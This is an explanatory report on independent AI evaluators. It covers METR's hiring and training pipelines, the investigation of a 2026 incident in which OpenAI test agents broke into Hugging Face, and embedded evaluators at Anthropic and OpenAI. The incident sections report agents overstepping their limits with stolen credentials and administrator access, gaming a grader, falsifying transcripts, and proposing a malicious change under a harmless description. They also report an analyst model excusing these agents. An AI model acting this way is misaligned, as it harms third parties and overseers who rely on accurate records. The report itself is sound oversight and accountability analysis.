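METR has recently recruited several established researchers. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team and announced plans in September 2026 to join METR, according to Rai (2026) in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*. Benton wanted to inform the public about AI risks from outside the companies. Josh Engels, now on METR's technical staff, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, and had studied interpretability as a doctoral student. Ryan Greenblatt, also on the technical staff, was chief scientist at Redwood Research, according to Forethought's *Ryan Greenblatt*.

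None of these moves increases the total number of people who can examine a model, but Benton's and Engels's moves increase the number who can do so independently. Of the three requirements described earlier, they kept their skill and gave up some access in exchange for more freedom to report. The public is more likely to hear what they find, but their former employers have lost people who could raise a problem internally before anyone outside knew about it. Engels was one of only eight people who signed the Google DeepMind team's paper on pragmatic interpretability.

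Greenblatt's move doesn't increase the number of independent researchers, because Redwood, like METR, is a nonprofit. Redwood has only about ten full-time-equivalent staff, so losing its chief scientist matters more to it than losing one researcher does to Anthropic. METR and Redwood sometimes examine the same company, and having two groups that can disagree is useful.

Barnes has argued that METR mostly avoids taking people from other safety work. In an online discussion before the latest hires, Barnes estimated that only two or three of METR's employees had been in full-time technical safety roles when they joined. A critic replied that about half the names on the staff page had been around the field for four to eight years, and listed 14 of them. Barnes went through the list and said that one had come straight from an undergraduate degree, another from a doctorate in theoretical computer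 science, and several others from policy or grant-making. Barnes conceded that the first estimate had overstated the case, but still thought METR had done little to reduce the supply of technical researchers.

Barnes has a stronger argument than the critic about technical staff, though the critic could fairly answer that policy people and grant-makers are also scarce. Barnes named 30 people at Anthropic who had already worked on technical safety for years at other companies, universities or nonprofits. If most of those names are right, Anthropic alone has taken about as many experienced researchers from the rest of the field as METR has employees. But Benton, Engels and Greenblatt don't fit Barnes's description of METR's hiring. As METR takes on harder assessments, it needs people who can lead them, and most such people already work in the field.

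Recruiting from the companies also makes it harder for METR to look independent. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned its ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses conflicts that it can't remove. These measures help, but in a field of a few hundred people an evaluator will often have to assess the work of former colleagues. METR could instead hire people who have never worked at a frontier company, but they would know less about where to look for problems.

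### How beginners learn the work

A beginner can learn the basics of interpretability quickly. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends three stages in a guide last updated in September 2025. In the first, which takes at most a month, the learner studies linear algebra, programs a small language model from scratch and tries out the main research techniques. The second is two to four weeks of throwaway projects that last one to five days each. The third consists of research sprints of one or two weeks, and the learner drops the project after each sprint unless it is going very well. Someone who follows this plan full time would begin serious research after about two months.

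In one of Nanda's exercises, the learner asks a chatbot to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then runs them through GPT-2 Small, an old open-weight model that needs little computing power. The learner averages each set's activations at one of the middle layers and subtracts the sad average from the happy one. The result is a list of numbers that should represent happiness. Adding it to the activations while the model is writing should make the text more cheerful, and a second model can score the text to check.

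As with the flattery probe, the difficult part is knowing what the numbers represent. If the chatbot put more exclamation marks in the happy prompts, they might represent exclamation marks. Nanda tells learners to treat every result as false until they have shown otherwise, and to be most suspicious of the exciting ones. This judgement takes longer to learn because the feedback is slower. A programmer finds out within minutes whether an experiment runs, but it can take weeks to find out that a project was a bad choice, and months to learn how to come up with good ones. Two months of study might therefore train people to assist usefully on an audit, but hardly any of them to lead one.

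Several programmes help beginners learn. ARENA publishes coding tutorials that Nanda recommends for the first stage, and also runs a course of about a month. MATS is more advanced and offers about three months of research under a mentor. Astra, a fellowship run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, lasts five months, and the current round runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Some AI companies run their own fellowships, which also let the companies try out possible recruits.

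The programmes do supply evaluators. Thomas Kwa did interpretability research through MATS before joining METR, according to METR's *Thomas Kwa*. But they also depend on evaluators to teach. MATS's *Neev Parikh* lists Parikh, who wants ten times as many people in the field, as a mentor. Mentoring beginners takes time away from testing models, so a field that is short of experienced people can't expand its training without slowing its other work for a while.

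Graduates still have to get through METR's selection process, which can include a coding test, take-home work, several interviews and a trial of about two days at the office. METR pays candidates for the tests and the trial. A nonprofit this size can't absorb many hiring mistakes, but judging all that work takes up its researchers' time.

### How many recruits a year

The hiring review estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If half of them stay in AI safety, the field gains 1,000 to 1,250 people. In McAleese's 2025 list, 37 percent of technical FTEs were at interpretability or evaluation organisations. If the new people divide in the same way, those organisations gain about 370 to 460 people a year. If 80 percent stay in AI safety, as MATS reports for its own participants, the gain is about 590 to 740.

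Both estimates are probably too high. They assume there are enough jobs, may double-count people who complete more than one fellowship, and don't subtract people who quit the field during the year. Still, even the lower estimate is more than the 222 FTEs McAleese found at these organisations in 2025, so the number of junior people could grow quickly.

Parikh's tenfold increase, from 222 people to 2,220, would take longer. At 370 to 460 new people a year, the field would need between four and five and a half years, even if nobody left. Most of the 2,220 would have only a few years' experience by then.

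Evaluators can shorten the wait by hiring from other professions, as METR is trying to do with its forensics job. Someone who has spent ten years investigating break-ins at banks already knows how to preserve evidence and reconstruct what an intruder did, though they would have to learn how AI agents behave. Hiring them also wouldn't take a researcher from another AI safety group.

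## Three investigators and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI didn't know they were its own until about a week later.

Three outsiders then investigated how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was still at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August and did some of the writing elsewhere. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on August 26. It is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for the report OpenAI published the same day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

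Soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated more deeply, ideally by independent researchers, The Decoder reported.

On July 29, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the models that took part, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any attempts at concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The first six resemble questions METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI added the last. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models. In six days they used about $400,000 worth, which is roughly what METR pays one evaluator for a year.

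### Sixty-five years of reading

The investigators relied mainly on a copy of an unauthorised message board, where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

The average length of the transcripts isn't public, because OpenAI redacted some of the figures on the volume of data. If it were 2 million tokens, for example, or about 1.5 million words, the 1,300 transcripts would total almost 2 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 working years of 2,000 hours each. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 typical novels. At 100,000 words a novel, that is about half the total in the example and would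 still take more than 30 working years to read.

If the three investigators had each read for ten hours a day, together they would have read 2.7 million words in six days, less than the length of two of the transcripts in the example.

The messages were short enough to skim. There were about 63,000, not counting the files, so at ten seconds each they would have taken 175 hours, nearly all the time the three investigators had. But the messages were hard to understand without the transcripts. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of some large project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

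### Handing the reading to AI

AI agents therefore did most of the reading. They ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and one agent would often direct many others. At the highest speed OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, they could in principle read every transcript in the example in under seven minutes.

Much of the work consisted of sweeps, in which the model went through the transcripts piece by piece, looking for one kind of behaviour. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, searched some of the transcripts for context, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators ran 12 sweeps over the full set. One looked for agents that had considered warning a human about what was happening, and found at most six, none of which had given a warning.

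The analysts' reports came to well over a thousand pages, which at 500 words a page would take one person more than 30 hours to read once. The investigators found them hard to follow and poorly prioritised. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, semi-jokingly called the whole effort a "slop-vestigation". The investigators checked what they could by hand, but often had to accept what the analysts told them. They didn't have time to read and use much of the final output from three of the sweeps, including one on how the agents organised themselves into teams.

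The investigators did catch some errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an episode in which an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-looking description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the third might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Albergotti likens this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers agreed to the job.

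The third error is the most worrying because it was part of a pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The resulting errors tended to favor the agents rather than cancel out, so a thousand pages of its summaries could make the agents look better than they were. Wijk and colleagues warn that their own impressions probably have some of this bias.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, since about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that their method was "completely not robust" to an analyst that held back the most concerning material. In experiments that test AI agents as auditors, researchers can plant a problem and see whether the agent finds it,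 but nobody had a set of correct findings to check the analysis of this incident against.

Some of the analysts' work could be checked against known facts. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so an analyst wrote software to estimate it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. The investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and compared them with the software's estimates, finding a median error of about 12 seconds. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions as a second check. A summary of why an agent did something is much harder to check, because someone has to read the transcript.

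The writer Robin Sloan points out another drawback of delegating the reading. If a model reads documents for you, you get answers to the questions you asked, but reading them yourself also gives you new questions. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where an early sweep for deception missed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators added a sweep for this only after finding examples in a follow-up analysis.

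Hugging Face's own investigators also used AI to read their logs. They began with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests for containing real attack commands, according to the programmer Simon Willison. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. METR and Redwood's team ran into similar filters at first, and OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. An investigator without the developer's help may have to use a weaker model.

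Albergotti concludes that using AI to keep other AI in check fell short in a real-world test. That seems too harsh, because the investigators say they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI. But they also think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors.

### What the second and third visits changed

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice and each time raised the amount of text their analysts could process.

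| Visit | Transcripts | Share of agents' activity covered | Token limit per minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| July 30–31 | about 80, then 285 | unknown | 40 million |
| August 5–6 | about 285 | about 30% | 180 million |
| August 15–16 | about 1,300 | over 90% | 400 million |

On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, but the full copy of the board arrived late on the last day. It had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, because they didn't know how complete the data was.

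Before the second visit, the investigators asked OpenAI for a broader set of data. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set, saying that it would take substantial extra time to assemble everything they had requested. So the investigators used the second visit partly to measure what was missing. An analyst picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and it could find the writers of only three of those.

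With only fifteen messages in the test, finding three is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and estimated the coverage at roughly 30 percent, so the investigators had been studying the incident with most of the activity missing. OpenAI had not necessarily tried to mislead them. Its own investigation was still going on, it had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and it helped to show how much the transcripts left out.

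For the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it found them with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the message board. The investigators repeated their test with 100 new messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind another six, but couldn't trace the last one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95 percent of the messages. A sample of 100 is not quite enough to establish that, since the true share could be as low as about 95 percent, but the result is clearly better than the second visit's.

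The new data changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence in them. After two visits, they knew that the agents had names and told each other to hold or go ahead, but Cotra told Patel that they couldn't tell whether this had any effect or was "weird play-acting". With nearly all the transcripts, they could follow a project from the agent that proposed it, through the agents that worked on it, to the results. They found that the agents had run large joint projects, and that some had risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

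They also learned on this visit that in about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of a command or result. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but better forgeries would be harder to detect, which is a serious problem for anyone who audits agents by reading transcripts. In October, METR argued that the tools companies use to observe their models should count as security-critical infrastructure.

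If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, the public would have had a report that relied on less than a third of the activity and didn't mention the forgeries. The extra visits depended on OpenAI's goodwill and on three people being free to return. The investigators could use the data only at OpenAI's offices, so when writing elsewhere they sometimes couldn't confirm details, such as whether one agent had gone through with a risky experiment or which agent a quotation came from.

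### What the investigators couldn't examine

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and between July 13 and 19 agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Patel considers this the most concerning part of the affair. Cotra replied that everything the investigators knew about it came from OpenAI's report, which they hadn't seen before publication and had no mandate to verify.

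The investigators also couldn't run the main model. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators couldn't repeat the test with one thing changed, as researchers normally would to find a cause. This weakens their answer to OpenAI's question about whether the test had contributed. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the test's target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, and the investigators concluded that this pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. That is plausible, and the transcripts support it, but Cotra told Patel that without new experiments they couldn't rule out that the test's hacking theme mattered too.

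The agreement excluded several other subjects:

- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach had spread
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were any good

The last three are mostly work for examiners who check a company's practices, so the three investigators didn't assess why OpenAI took a week to notice the break-in. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report also leaves out the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. The outside report describes the instructions, including a rule that agents should use only the intended method, but doesn't print them in full.

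Three people could hardly have covered all these subjects in six days, so the narrow scope was partly due to the team's size. Team size doesn't explain the choice of dates, because the same three people could instead have investigated the week when agents got into OpenAI's own systems.

Investigating whether there is a broader pattern would take many more people. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. This investigation took four weeks from the agreement to publication. If thirty other incidents each occupied three people for that long, the work would take about seven person-years, and METR and Redwood had only about 45 staff between them. Most of the incidents were probably simpler, but the agents in future ones will probably produce more text.

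### Who controlled the report

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It limited the published report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to the company had more than a hundred, so they paraphrased others. They state at the top of the published report that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

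The report soon drew criticism in Washington. Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter in September in which the senator told OpenAI that it might have limited an independent audit. The letter cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and provided data on only a single week. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a news story about another senator's inquiry, called the outside investigation "incomplete and limited in scope". Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI for the agents' logs, and the company referred him to the METR and Redwood report, among other documents, using a narrow outside report to respond to a much wider question. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office calls that answer insufficient.

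An online commenter went further and argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. OpenAI could cut the text, and if it disliked the result, it could refuse to invite METR next time or stop providing free computing. The commenter thought the investigators had done a great job under the circumstances, but wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes.

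Wijk and colleagues answered much of this in a footnote to their report. They wrote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected judgment calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions on the seven questions.

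That answer is unusually frank and is a partial concession. Investigators who publish only what they believe can still soften a sentence so that they are invited back. But the report doesn't read like a favour to OpenAI. The Decoder, summarising OpenAI's first account, wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to their test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the grading. The investigators also published the weaknesses of their method in enough detail for critics to use against them.

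OpenAI's control over the scope probably limited what the public learned more than its redactions did. Both problems will probably persist while access is voluntary. Cotra told Patel that no authority or industry standard requires companies to track and report such incidents. Reporting laws could change that, and longer placements inside companies would give investigators more time. But unless companies have to let investigators in, METR will have to consider whether a harsh report could prevent it from getting the next investigation.

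## Outside evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The three investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days at OpenAI's offices. On September 12, 2026, less than three weeks after their report came out, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders a longer stay. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that independent evaluators would work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow and give them "employee-like access".

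Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months with some of the access its own staff have. By mid-November, Anthropic had brought in six people from METR and hired the consulting firm Accenture, while OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI, which brings the known headcount at the two companies to twelve.

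No law required any of this. The closest thing to an official requirement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it isn't legally binding. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign.

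The accord calls for four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator and negotiate what that evaluator may see and say.

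### Anthropic's terms

The six METR staff have company computers, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on October 15. Employees may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

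According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six evaluators also work separately from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. That protects the company's secrets, but a researcher with a puzzling result probably can't ask most of METR for help.

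METR decides what to publish about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered. METR pays for the work with its own money.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top one, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those in the bottom tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it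 will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

Accenture's role involves much more money. Its AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, enough to fund 800 people at $500,000 each. That is more than all the technical safety staff McAleese counted in 2025, though much of the money may go to computing.

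On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about what would make embedded evaluators independent. They wrote that an evaluator should not have other significant business with a frontier company, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture seems not to meet the first condition, because it has had a partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to its corporate clients.

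Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially. Accenture as a whole doesn't, since it has annual revenue of about $70 billion and could afford to lose Anthropic as a customer. Faculty is far smaller, and its managers may not think they could afford to.

### Eleven weeks of measuring Anthropic's speed

METR was already working inside Anthropic when Amodei made the pledge. From August 12 to October 29, it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, described this study as separate from the embedded evaluators. Even so, the study is the best evidence so far of what a long stay can produce.

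The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people did the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that is almost 140 working days, between seven and eight times as many as the Hugging Face investigators spent at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

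The team examined test results for released and unreleased models, and figures on computing power and staffing. It also interviewed about 15 employees, or roughly one in 350. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score so that researchers can compare models from different years. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

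Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from other developers. The 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could well be nearer 1.3 or 3.

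This covers only well-specified tasks, where a computer or an expert can easily check an answer. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, this means Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration.

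Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model gave a far higher figure, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered informal polls with little thought and because one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish.

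With inside access, METR arrived at a higher estimate than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR had data on newer models that nobody outside could use. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could still argue from the public models alone that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the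 private version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the judgment was.

### The evidence that readers can't see

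METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. METR had trouble even describing some of the cuts without revealing what they covered.

The redactions affect the forecast more than the headline figure. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, so readers who want to know whether AI progress will keep accelerating can't examine METR's reasons.

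McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an exact account of what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument against publishing the details, but a second evaluator or a government agency could still read the full report in confidence and say whether it supports the conclusions.

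Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that an evaluator's word isn't enough and that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Until that changes, Cotra wants the evidence made public so that others can debate it.

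Investors accept a financial audit without seeing the ledgers because accountants largely agree on how to read them. METR's staff had no such agreement. They disagreed among themselves on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material.

The six embedded staff have better terms on paper. In the 11-week study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but now it can redact only what falls within one of the narrow categories. The effect will depend on how the company interprets those categories, because details of training and computing are commercially sensitive but also central to many questions about risk.

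### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first placements on November 16. It calls them "embedded assessments" and gives each organisation a different subject.

Apollo's six researchers will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. They will look for signs that training rewarded such behaviour and that models have attempted it during internal use. They can see selected training data, monitoring records and transcripts that include the models' reasoning, and can query checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

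METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is smaller than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. The scope of a second project, on the software that monitors agents, has not yet been agreed.

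Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, thezvi reports. A follow-up of about eight weeks may come in early 2027.

Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, and its placement is the only one focused mainly on interpretability. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. That suggests some independence, but it also shows how close an evaluator can become to the company it evaluates. It isn't clear who pays the three assessors other than METR.

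Apollo will publish two reports and draw its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. The rules on conversations are stricter. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, such as from the monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

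Apollo's researchers can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, the researchers have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem without the company's knowledge would have to go elsewhere. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI helped the Hugging Face investigators, for example, measure how much their transcripts left out.

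OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with evaluators, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

That may be true of each project, but it isn't what Altman promised. An assessor with an agreed list of models, dates and colleagues can't follow a suspicion from one team to another the way an OpenAI employee can. thezvi also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The Hugging Face investigators also had to leave that out.

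### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, while evaluators were negotiating these terms, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the incident. Jasmine Wang had helped start a campaign among employees of AI companies for slower development.

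Korbak and Balesni both linked their dismissals to outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave, verbally and without details, was the way Korbak communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni reported being told in an exit call that OpenAI had lost trust because Balesni spoke too much to third-party safety organisations. Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

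OpenAI said it fired Wang for opening an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang replied that the access dated from earlier work and that the IT department hadn't removed it when asked.

OpenAI said that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three had also written a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. METR declined to comment.

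Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI hasn't published what the researchers allegedly shared. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi found that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but those commentators hadn't seen the evidence either.

Whatever the answer, an engineer who knows that two colleagues lost their jobs after working with evaluators, but doesn't know what they did wrong, has good reason to say as little as possible to Apollo's six. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing rules, with examples, on what employees may tell an assessor. The approved list may even help a little, since the people on it at least know they are allowed to talk.

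### Are they like bank examiners?

Regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because those banks know their own risks better than any outsider does. Anthropic compares METR's team to these examiners, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks people with an employee's access will also receive as many documents as an employee, and a team of six will spend most of its time keeping up.

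JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, is an example of how many outside examiners can work inside one company. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 staff from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, worked there. The bank then had about 260,000 employees.

| | Examiners at JPMorgan Chase, 2012 | METR's team at Anthropic, 2026 |
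|---|---|---|
| People inside | about 110 | 6 |
| Employees per examiner | about 2,400 | about 900 |
| Access to records | by law | by agreement, with exceptions |
| Power to order changes | yes, through their agencies | no |
| Publication of findings | generally confidential | public, with redactions |
| Source of money | partly compulsory fees on banks | METR's donors |

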